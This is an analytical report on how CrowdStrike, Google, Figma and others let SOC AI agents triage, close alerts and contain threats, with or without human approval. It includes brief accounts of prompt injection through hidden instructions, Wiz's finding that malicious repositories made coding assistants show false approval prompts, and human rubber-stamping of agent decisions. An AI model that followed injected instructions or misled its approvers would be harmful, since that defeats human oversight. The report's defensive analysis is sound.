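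## CrowdStrike's and Google's SOC agents: investigation first, action by permission

CrowdStrike and Google sell AI agents for security operations centers that investigate alerts without asking but don't contain threats until the customer allows it. Microsoft Defender, by contrast, contains devices and accounts unless the customer opts out. CrowdStrike and Google customers can also let the agents close alerts as harmless. A wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrongly disconnected computer, though closing an alert sounds less drastic.

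### Charlotte AI, from triage to orchestration

CrowdStrike calls the AI agents in its Falcon security software Charlotte AI. In February 2025, it released the Detection Triage agent (CrowdStrike, 2025), which decides whether the threat in each new alert is real, assigns a priority and recommends what to do. CrowdStrike trained it on millions of decisions by Falcon Complete, its team of analysts who defend customers' systems for a fee. The company said the agent saved customers more than 40 hours of work a week on average. It assumed five minutes per alert, so the average customer must have had about 480 alerts a week.

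CrowdStrike (2025) announced two additions in April. Agentic Response generates the questions an experienced analyst would ask about an incident, such as which machines the attacker reached, and searches Falcon's data for the answers. Agentic Workflows lets customers put a language model inside a SOAR playbook.

AgentWorks followed in the autumn and lets customers build their own agents by describing the task, the data and the authorized actions in plain language. In November CrowdStrike (2025) announced Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which coordinates CrowdStrike's agents with those of customers and other companies. Since September 2026, several agents can investigate laptops, logins and cloud services at the same time, reach a joint verdict and return it with response actions ready to run, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike gives AI agents an identity provider, parallel SOC investigations*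 (2026). This feature is still in public preview.

### How a customer gives permission

Charlotte AI "does not take automated response actions by default", according to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. The ready-made agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations, which puts response at L1. An authorized member of the customer's security team must configure any action that affects the organization's systems, and can set it to run at once or wait for approval. CrowdStrike has an obvious reason to leave this decision to customers, since its own faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024.

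Customers can also set the conditions for an action. A CrowdStrike executive told Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* that these include confidence thresholds, the minimum confidence the agent must have in its verdict. A workflow can take the type of machine into account too. Suppose a furniture retailer sets these rules:

| Verdict and confidence | Machine | What the workflow does | Level |
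|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, 95% or higher | Employee's laptop | Isolates the laptop at once | L3 |
| Real threat, 95% or higher | Server | Asks an analyst to approve isolation | L2 |
| False alarm, 98% or higher | Employee's laptop | Closes the alert at once | L3 |
| Any other result | Any machine | Leaves the alert for an analyst, with a recommendation | L1 |

While the security team is asleep one night, a spreadsheet on a buyer's laptop starts a script that downloads a program from an unfamiliar address. The triage agent judges the threat real with 97% confidence, and the workflow isolates the laptop. If the alert had come from the server that handles online orders, the workflow would have contacted the analyst on call instead. The shop could have kept taking orders until the analyst answered, but the attacker would also have stayed connected. If the agent had been only 90% confident,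 either alert would have waited in the queue until somebody looked at it.

The retailer's staff can read these rules and see what each verdict leads to, but they can't predict the verdict. Agentic Workflows can make the response less predictable too. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a language model uses company policies to decide whether to contain a device. The customer approves the policies but relies on the model to interpret them correctly.

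CrowdStrike calls all these arrangements bounded autonomy, a term Ghanem uses only for L3. CrowdStrike's *Orchestrate the agentic security workforce* says customers can choose anything "from human-in-the-loop approval to fully autonomous execution". In CrowdStrike's usage, the term therefore means that customers can set limits, however strict or loose. They have more say than Defender's customers do.

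It therefore also matters who can edit the rules. CrowdStrike limits agents' actions according to users' roles and logs those actions, but such controls can fail. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* describes a flaw in one vendor's product, disclosed in August 2026, that let people who could write detection rules trigger response actions they had no permission to take.

### Google's agents

Google announced nine categories of agents in April 2025, according to Vectra AI, which competes in this market. The categories were data management, alert triage, investigation, response, threat research, threat hunting, malware analysis, exposure management and detection engineering.

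Google has since combined triage and investigation in one agent. By June 2026 the agent was generally available and had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* also describes agents for detection engineering and threat hunting, without giving their release status. Vectra AI says further agents are in preview. Google's page lists no separate response agent, and Google handles response by combining its agents with playbooks.

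Once a customer has opted in, the triage and investigation agent starts automatically, by default five minutes after an alert so that related records can arrive first. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* explains that the agent first looks for signs that the alert is harmless and ends the investigation if the risk is low. Otherwise it checks files and internet addresses against Google's threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and chooses further searches based on what it finds. An investigation takes about a minute on average and 20 minutes at most.

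The agent then reports whether the alert is a true or false positive, its confidence in that verdict and what the analyst could investigate next. The agent doesn't act on the verdict, but a customer's playbook can. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* suggests isolating a machine automatically if the verdict is "malicious" and only flagging it for review if the verdict is "suspicious". A playbook can also wait for approval before it isolates anything.

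Google promises that analysts keep "absolute control" of critical, high-impact actions. But its guide recommends isolating some machines without approval, so that control may only mean that analysts wrote the playbook.

With the default delay, a playbook would typically isolate a machine about six minutes after the alert, compared with about two minutes for Defender in the QNET case. Six minutes is soon enough for the average attacker, who takes 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, but far too late for the fastest, who took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026).

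The agent may also be unable to examine every alert. Google's guide gives a typical limit of about ten investigations an hour, five of them automatic. That allows about 120 automatic investigations a day, less than 3% of the 4,484 daily alerts in the study that Mohsin and colleagues cite. Vectra AI found the same limit in the terms of a trial that ended in August 2026. Google planned to follow the trial with a metered allowance for one subscription tier and no access for the other, so some customers may now have a different limit.

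Other vendors also leave containment to the customer. Dropzone AI's agent, which works with Google's platform, can disable an account an attacker has created, but only if the customer configures it to.

### Closing an alert is also an action

Closing an alert removes it from the analysts' queue. Suppose instead that the triage agent wrongly judges the script on the buyer's laptop to be harmless, with 98% confidence, and the retailer's workflow closes the alert. On Tuesday the attacker uses the buyer's password to log in to a file server, which raises a new, minor alert. An analyst who saw both alerts might recognize an attack, but only the second is in the queue.

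If the workflow had wrongly isolated the laptop, the buyer would have called the help desk on Monday. When a program wrongly closes an alert, nobody calls to report it. An analyst can easily reopen the alert, but only after suspecting a mistake.

A wrong closure could also affect later investigations, because CrowdStrike's agents now share a memory of earlier decisions in the customer's systems. That memory could help an agent connect Tuesday's login with the earlier alert. But if the agent treats the closure as evidence that the laptop is safe, it could make another mistake.

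Leaving every alert open isn't safe either, because SOC teams already ignore many of them. An agent that wrongly closes a few alerts could still be an improvement if it gave analysts time to read the rest.

Customers can let both companies' systems close alerts unattended, which is L3. In its 2025 announcement, CrowdStrike credited Detection Triage with "closing low-risk alerts", which sounds automatic, but the company now says that security teams decide which alerts to close, using their own criteria and playbooks. Google's agent can end its own investigation of a low-risk alert, but closing the alert requires a playbook. CrowdStrike describes its newest investigation agents as "clearing queues, or escalating", and it is unclear whether they can close alerts before a customer sets rules for this.

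Some customers already automate similar work. CrowdStrike reports that a healthcare organization saves 75 hours a month by automating the handling of 900 false alarms. According to CrowdStrike's *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC*, a German municipality built an agent that writes rules for hiding reports of software flaws and calculates an expiry date for them, so a bad rule shouldn't hide a flaw forever.

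### What "over 98% accuracy" measures

CrowdStrike advertises that Detection Triage is over 98% accurate. In footnotes, it defines accuracy as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of the Falcon Complete analysts. When the agent launched, CrowdStrike (2025) used the more precise term "agreement rate".

Agreement with experienced analysts is useful evidence, but analysts make mistakes. CrowdStrike trained the agent on the same team's decisions, so it may have learned some of their mistakes, and any it repeats are counted as successes. A customer's systems may also differ from those the team usually sees.

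The analysts' decisions may not be independent of the agent's, either. CrowdStrike (2025) says Falcon Complete analysts review Charlotte AI's results as part of their daily work. An analyst who sees the agent's verdict first may go along with it, which would raise the agreement rate. In BizTech's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), Austin Murphy, CrowdStrike's head of managed services, says analysts also work on the same alerts in parallel with the agents, and the company then compares the results. That is a better test, provided the analysts can't see the agents' verdicts. Murphy calls it "human on the loop", using the phrase in yet another sense.

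Even if the analysts were perfect, one overall percentage would not be enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks. A program that called every alert harmless would be right 98% of the time and miss every attack. CrowdStrike's agent is presumably much better than that, but a customer who wants to close alerts automatically needs to know how many real threats the agent dismisses.

According to Vectra AI, researchers at a cloud provider reported that their own agent recognized 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. This company was also testing its own system, but readers can at least tell from its separate figures that the agent missed about three attacks in 100.

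CrowdStrike's other comparisons also need careful reading. In March 2026, the company announced "3x higher triage accuracy" with new models from Nvidia (CrowdStrike, 2026). The footnote shows that the new model confidently classified more alerts as harmless than the existing one did, which an overconfident model could also do. The company also claimed that its agent investigated up to five times faster than people, but it compared the agent's average of 8.5 minutes with the longest human investigation, which took 48 minutes.

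### CrowdStrike's test of automatic closing

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, CrowdStrike researchers Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a triage system on 388,336 Windows alerts that analysts had already judged. Analysts told the researchers they would be comfortable with alerts being closed automatically if at least 98% of the closed alerts were harmless.

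The system uses two language models. The first reads details such as the command that ran, the program that started it and how common it is, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. By then it is almost always certain of the verdict, even when it is wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Both started from the same Nvidia model, so Ghanem's objection to closely related checkers also applies here.

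One alert warned of "process injection", in which malicious code hides inside a legitimate program. The first model classified the alert as harmless because Windows had started PowerPoint in a normal way and this was common. The second model's confidence was 0.99, high enough to close the alert automatically.

The alert also recorded "Parent process was killed", so a security program, presumably Falcon, had already acted on this false alarm. CrowdStrike's statement about automated responses applies to Charlotte AI, not to Falcon's older protections.

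The researchers used two weeks of alerts to set the confidence threshold, and reached the 98% target on those alerts. They then tested the system on 42,686 alerts from the following week. For comparison, they tested a model that gave only a verdict, without reasoning. The last two columns follow from the published percentages:

| System | Closed alerts that were harmless | Harmless alerts closed, per 1,000 harmless alerts | Malicious alerts closed along with them |
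|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 98.3% | 218 | About 4 |
| Reasoning and confidence estimate | 90.8% | 648 | About 66 |

The reasoning system closed three times as many harmless alerts, but also about 17 times as many malicious ones. A malicious alert doesn't always mean a serious attack, and one attack can raise several alerts, so some closures would have done little harm. Still, the system missed the analysts' target by a wide margin the very next week. Khanna and colleagues recommend continued monitoring and regular recalibration. A stricter threshold might also help, but the system would then close fewer alerts.

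CrowdStrike left this problem out when it publicized the study. Its *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports that the share of harmless alerts closed rose from 21.8% to 64.8%, and gives the precision of both results as 98%. But in the test week, the reasoning system's precision was 90.8%.

Overall accuracy in CrowdStrike's study was 82.6%, far below the advertised 98%. The two figures may cover different models and alerts, since CrowdStrike presents the study as a guide to where its triage is heading. But both figures come from CrowdStrike and rely on analysts' judgments, so the difference deserves an explanation.

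Customers who build their own triage agents may get worse results. Without special training, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 identified 47% of the malicious alerts in a sample of 1,000 alerts. If a customer had let it close every alert it classified as harmless, it would have closed more than half of the malicious ones. Newer models may do better.

A customer can check an agent by having analysts review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing its verdicts. In a sample of 50, they should find about one mistake if 98% of closures are right, and four or five if 90.8% are. The check would take about four hours at the five minutes per alert that CrowdStrike uses to calculate time savings, but one analyst would need more than a working week at the roughly one hour per alert that Khanna and colleagues give.

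## What security teams allow in practice, and the argument for allowing more

CrowdStrike and Google let customers decide whether an agent may act without approval. Surveys from 2026 suggest that most security teams don't allow it, and those that do mostly limit it to low-risk actions. Companies that sell AI security products paid for many of these surveys, and the samples are often small.

### What teams let the AI do

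The most detailed figures come from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, which sells AI agents for SOCs. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of them already ran AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or testing it. The results for AI users therefore rest on about 100 people.

| What the AI may do | Share of AI users | Level |
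|---|---|---|
| Read and triage alerts only | 13% | L1 |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% | L1 |
| Carry out low-risk actions automatically | 30% | L3 for those actions |
| Carry out low- and medium-risk actions automatically | 13% | L3 for those actions |

No respondents said they gave the AI full, unsupervised autonomy, but 43% allow some automatic action (the bottom two rows combined). With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 33% to 53%, even if ViB had picked its respondents at random. The survey had no answer option for L2, in which the AI acts after a person approves, so teams that work this way probably chose "recommend".

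ViB also asked how teams check the AI's verdicts. Of the respondents, 57% said a person reviews every verdict before anyone closes the alert, 40% said senior analysts check a sample, and 5% said they have no formal process. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently give several answers. The share who don't let the AI carry out any actions is also 57%, but these may not be the same people.

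Security teams' caution is understandable. Only 30% of AI users said the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, and 22% put agreement between 50% and 69%. CrowdStrike advertises over 98% agreement for its own agent.

Darktrace, which sells software that can stop attacks automatically, found even less autonomy. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals said AI in their security operations center could act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it could only recommend actions.

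The gap between ViB's 43% and Darktrace's 14% is smaller than it looks. The 43% covers only AI users, and they make up 17% of ViB's 250 respondents. But nearly everyone in Darktrace's survey said AI played some role in their SOC, so the different denominators may not fully explain the gap. "Low-risk actions" could also include adding a note to a ticket, which few people would call remediation.

Answers also vary by role. Among chief information security officers, 18% told Darktrace that their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Only 5% of the officers said their AI could do no more than recommend actions, compared with 27% of the analysts. Darktrace suspects that the analysts are more realistic, in which case the overall figure of 14% may be too high.

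It isn't clear how many security teams use AI agents. In Darktrace's survey, 67% of respondents said they used agentic AI. But according to Vectra AI, the research firm Gartner estimated in June 2026 that AI SOC agents had reached 1% to 5% of their market. Some of Darktrace's respondents may have counted ordinary automation as agentic AI.

### Whether practice has moved

In the SANS Institute's annual survey of SOC staff, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). The survey had 444 respondents, far more than ViB's 100 AI users, but its published results include no question about human approval.

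The other 43% used the tools informally. An analyst who pastes a suspicious command into a chatbot and then decides what to do is working at L1, whether or not the employer has a policy. These teams may not have decided where to require human approval. Crowley worries that they will get "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

A year earlier, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 40% used AI outside a defined workflow and no more than 30% used it within one. Formal use has therefore grown by at least six percentage points. That could mean that AI takes more automatic action, or only that more teams have a written procedure for consulting AI.

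Prophet also commissioned a survey of 282 security leaders in 2025. *AI Becomes the New Backbone of Security Operations, But Challenges Remain* (Doyle, 2025) reports that 40% of alerts were never fully investigated. In 2026, respondents left 28% uninvestigated. AI may have contributed to the drop, but the respondents also changed, and the wording may have too.

None of these surveys gives an earlier figure for what teams allowed AI to do, so they can't show whether customers have been removing approval gates. Use has grown, but satisfaction with the results has not. Vectra AI reports that 63% of respondents to a separate SANS survey on AI saw significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. Some of that increase may come from people who hadn't used the tools enough a year earlier to notice their faults.

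### Figma's agents

The design-software company Figma says its AI agents work with Panther, a system that collects security records and raises alerts. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security*, the agents can search cloud, login and code-hosting records, along with more than 100 other sources, and prepare code fixes.

When an alert arrives, a triage agent reads the Slack discussion about it and guidance it has saved from earlier work. It can look up similar alerts and ask a second agent to write database queries. The system also remembers how the databases are organized, so it doesn't have to work this out again for every alert, as tl;dr sec's *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR* explains.

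Suppose an alert goes off because a private storage folder has become public. The agent might find that an engineer changed a configuration file an hour earlier, and that the same mistake had set off an alert in March. It then writes a correction and opens a pull request, which is a draft by default. On GitHub, nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready, so the agent can't quietly change the company's systems this way.

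Figma reports that the agents cut the time to resolve complex alerts by about 70% and the number of calls to on-call staff by 20%. Calls fell because the agents lowered the severity of some alerts. When an agent does this at night, it decides without human approval that nobody needs to be woken. This is L3, even though fixing code still requires a person. If the agent is wrong, an attacker may have several hours before an analyst looks at the alert. Neither account gives the number of alerts that the agents downgraded by mistake.

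Most of the safety controls are in the tools the agents use. A tool that always opens pull requests as drafts does so even when an attacker has tricked the model. Figma's precaution against posting sensitive data in public Slack channels is weaker, because it relies on instructions to the model.

Figma's success may not be typical of teams that build their own agents. In the ViB survey, 72% of AI users had tried to build their own tools. Of those, 46% had since dropped or replaced them, or never got them into production.

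Another engineering team, from a large online platform, told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that "we abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy in favor of LangGraph's bounded creativity model". LangGraph is a toolkit for building agents as a set of connected steps. Developers can fix the order of the steps and let the model reason freely within each one.

Vectra AI treats this as strong evidence against handing whole tasks to AI. But the team limited how freely its agents could choose their next step, which is different from requiring human approval.

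### The argument for removing approval

People who want fewer approval gates mostly argue from the speed of attacks. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) says it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and fix threats at machine speed. OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton told Black Hat that fully automated attacks "are real now", according to Mastercard (2026). Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) describes an attack in which the intruder went from exploring the network to moving through it so fast that defenders had very little time to respond.

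The ViB survey shows how long an agent might wait for human approval. Analysts took a median of 23 minutes to pick up a new alert, and an average of 55. If an agent investigated instantly and its request for approval then waited the median 23 minutes, that would use up most of the 29 minutes that the average attacker in CrowdStrike's data needs to reach a second machine. Teams can shorten the wait by calling someone for urgent requests, though no analyst could keep up with the fastest attackers.

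This is a good argument for automatic containment when the evidence is strong. It applies less to actions that don't stop the attacker, such as deleting old files or telling customers about the incident.

Advocates also point to all the alerts that nobody reads. Estimates differ widely:

| Source | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai, for Prophet Security | Median of about 100, mean close to 1,000 | 28% on average |
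| Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* | Upwards of 3,000 | Nearly half in many organizations |
| TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) | 4,330 on average | 63% |

The word "investigated" must mean different things in these two sources. TechSpective's figures come from a study sponsored by Crogl, another seller of AI for SOCs. In that study, the average organization had seven people handling alerts. If they investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts in an eight-hour day without automation, each person would have had about two minutes per alert. In the ViB survey, a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average.

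The neglected alerts sometimes matter. In the ViB survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to put customer data, systems or the business at risk. Databricks, a data-software company, built 17 agents to triage its low-severity alerts. It says the agents examine every one, with a true-positive rate ten times that of its high- and medium-severity escalations. An automatic first look can therefore find attacks that a team would have missed because it rated the alerts as low-severity.

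But a team can automate investigation without letting the AI contain threats. It can even leave closing alerts to people and use the AI's verdicts only to decide which alerts analysts read first. The backlog is a much stronger reason to let the AI read and search without approval than to let it disable accounts without approval.

The third complaint is that approval becomes a formality. Darktrace writes in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that relying on human confirmation delays the response, tires analysts and leaves gaps when they are busy or away. Companies may soon have thousands of agents, and TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports doubts that human approval is always the right safeguard for them.

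Whether people can review every verdict depends on the number of alerts. At the five minutes per verdict that CrowdStrike assumes for triage, 100 alerts a day would take one analyst a full working day, and a thousand would take ten analysts. If an organization with a thousand alerts a day and three analysts required human review of everything, the analysts would have about a minute and a half for each verdict.

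There is little direct evidence of how often analysts approve without looking. "Stop Pressing 1: Measuring Human Rubber-Stamping in Agent Oversight", a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, suggests that researchers have at least begun to measure it. The ViB results suggest that many reviewers still do real work. AI users said that AI had cut investigation time by about a third on average, and the time should have fallen much further if people were simply clicking "approve".

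An approval prompt can also mislead someone who does read it. According to InfoQ, the security company Wiz found that malicious code repositories could make six AI coding assistants show users harmless-looking approval requests. Reading more carefully wouldn't solve that problem, because the information in the prompt would be false.

### The argument for keeping approval

Agents still make serious mistakes. Vectra AI describes a test published in July 2026 in which researchers gave 23 language models simulated networks that attackers had broken into. The models could usually find the problems that alerts pointed to but had more trouble with intrusions that had raised no alert. None found and repaired all the damage on any of the ten networks. Newer models may do better, but a team that let one of these models handle recovery unattended could easily have put a compromised machine back into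 service.

Some agents also give different answers to the same question. Vectra AI quotes the Forrester analyst Allie Mellen, who had dismissed the autonomous SOC altogether in 2022, as saying "It's difficult to trust a technology that won't always answer in the same way." A customer can check for this problem by running old alerts through the agent several times.

But people also make mistakes, so an agent's error rate is hard to judge without a human rate to compare it with. The cloud provider whose agent recognized 97.1% of real attacks assumed that an experienced analyst working under time pressure would recognize 85% to 90% of them. It also assumed that analysts would reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, about the same as the agent's 73.4%. The company chose the baseline and assessed its own agent, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agent is better than people.

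A reviewer is useful mainly when their mistakes differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent misses 3% of attacks and a reviewer who starts from scratch misses 12%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 0.4%. If the reviewer reads the agent's verdict first and always agrees, the rate stays at 3% and the company pays the reviewer for nothing. Most reviewers probably fall in between.

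Manipulation is another reason to keep people involved. Attackers can hide instructions in the text that an agent reads, or switch off logging. Vectra AI warns that an agent may not notice that the logs have stopped, whereas an experienced analyst might. Attackers can also trigger automatic containment on purpose, as in Enriquez's test.

Human approval protects against an attacker who tricks the agent only if the reviewer has evidence the attacker couldn't alter. An analyst who reads the same falsified log as the agent may reach the same wrong conclusion. Calling the employee whose account is about to be disabled would often tell the analyst more. Restricting the agent's tools also helps, because an agent with no permission to delete mail can't be tricked into deleting it.

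Accountability is another concern, because if an agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's booking system, somebody has to explain why it was allowed to. Rapid7 (2026), which sells managed security services, says executives were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. It lists over-reliance, fading analyst skills and unexplained decisions among the risks.

When a person approves each action, it is easy to hold that person responsible for mistakes, but perhaps unfair. If analysts have a minute and a half per verdict, they will take the blame for mistakes they had no time to find. Whoever decided how much the agent could do, and how many people would check it, had more influence on the outcome. That is a reason to name the person who grants the agent its authority, which a company can do whether or not someone approves each action.

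In a survey that Help Net Security cites, security practitioners ranked review by analysts among the most effective defenses against AI-enabled threats. The other top choices were detecting unusual behavior, training users and zero trust, which means checking every request for access. This is only their opinion, but they chose both automatic and human defenses, so they don't seem to regard the two as alternatives.

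### Authority for one kind of action at a time

A security team can set a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action an agent might take, rather than one level for the whole agent. It can keep these levels in a written record with an entry for each workflow. Each entry also lists the person who answers for the agent, the remaining risks and the date the permission expires.

Suppose the furniture retailer gives an agent the job of dealing with stolen passwords. The head of security operations answers for it, and the permissions last until June 30:

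| Kind of action | What the agent may do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search login and email records | L4 |
| Changes it can reverse itself | Disable up to five ordinary staff accounts per incident | L3 |
| Spending | Run up to $200 of extra searches per incident | L3 |
| Deleting | Remove mail-forwarding rules that the attacker created | L2 |
| Sending messages outside the team | Draft a warning to a supplier | L1 |

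The agent needs approval to delete a rule because it can't restore the rule without a saved copy, and the rule may be evidence. A person decides whether to send the supplier a warning because nobody can unsend it. If a sixth account seems compromised, the agent asks before disabling it.

On July 1, any permission above L2 drops to L2 unless the head of security operations has renewed it. This forces someone to look at the agent's record, but if the head of security operations is on vacation and forgets to renew a permission, the agent will wait for approval during the next night-time attack. The team should therefore get a reminder well before July 1.

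Security teams should also reconsider the decision when the model changes, because the old model's record may be a poor guide to how the new one will behave. This may be hard for customers whose vendors constantly update their products.

A team can give the agent more authority after it does well under supervision. For example, the team might let it isolate laptops without approval after three months in which analysts approved every isolation it proposed and found no mistakes. This is sensible in principle, but most teams will have too few cases to judge the agent's reliability. A team with 20 isolations a year would see about five in three months, and an agent that is wrong 25% of the time would still get all five right 24% of the time.

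To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 correct isolations in a row, which would take 15 years at that pace. Small teams will also have to rely on other evidence, such as the agent's results on old incidents, staged attacks on test machines, or the vendor's results from many customers. None of these is as good as a long record on the team's own network.

A simpler arrangement is a list of small, reversible actions that the team has approved in advance. Each action has a named approver and written instructions for undoing it, and any action not on the list needs a person's approval. The list is easy to check because whether an action is on it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

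It still needs a limit on the total, because many small actions can add up to a lockout that nobody is able to undo.

Cloudflare's Matt Silverlock proposes limits on an AI agent that tighten as it works. In his Agent Access Model, which tl;dr sec summarizes, an agent gets short-lived credentials for one task, and a separate system checks each request. Certain events remove some of the agent's abilities for the rest of the task. For instance, before an agent reads confidential accounts, it loses the connections it could use to send them elsewhere.

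In a SOC, the same rule could stop an agent from posting to a public channel once it had opened an employee's mailbox. An attacker who had hidden instructions in an email might still influence the agent's verdict but couldn't use the agent to leak the mailbox. Many SOC agents serve several people with different access rights, and Silverlock says that setting permissions for such agents remains an unsolved problem.

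All these arrangements depend on software that can enforce them. If an email system uses a single permission for reading and deleting, the retailer can't let its agent do one without the other. The retailer would then have to either rely on the agent to follow instructions or keep it out of the mailboxes.

### Official guidance

Government guidance so far deals mostly with how to secure AI agents and covers little about how much authority a SOC should give them. Vectra AI found the same focus in every major government and standards document on agentic AI.

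The most relevant guidance comes from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which on May 1, 2026 published advice on adopting agentic AI services carefully. According to Vectra AI, it covers five kinds of risk: agents gaining excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, unintended behavior, failures that spread from one system to another, and unclear accountability.

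These risks apply to defensive agents too. Vectra AI uses them to draw up questions for security operations centers, such as what an agent's most drastic permitted action is, what would stop one wrong verdict from leading to more, and who is responsible if an agent wrongly isolates a system. The questions are useful, but they are a vendor's interpretation of the guidance, not official requirements.

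The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for discussion in January 2026. In February it launched an initiative on standards for agents' security, identity and ability to work together.

NIST's general advice on incident response (Nelson et al.) is probably more useful to a team deciding whether an agent may isolate a laptop without human approval, since it at least addresses automatic containment.
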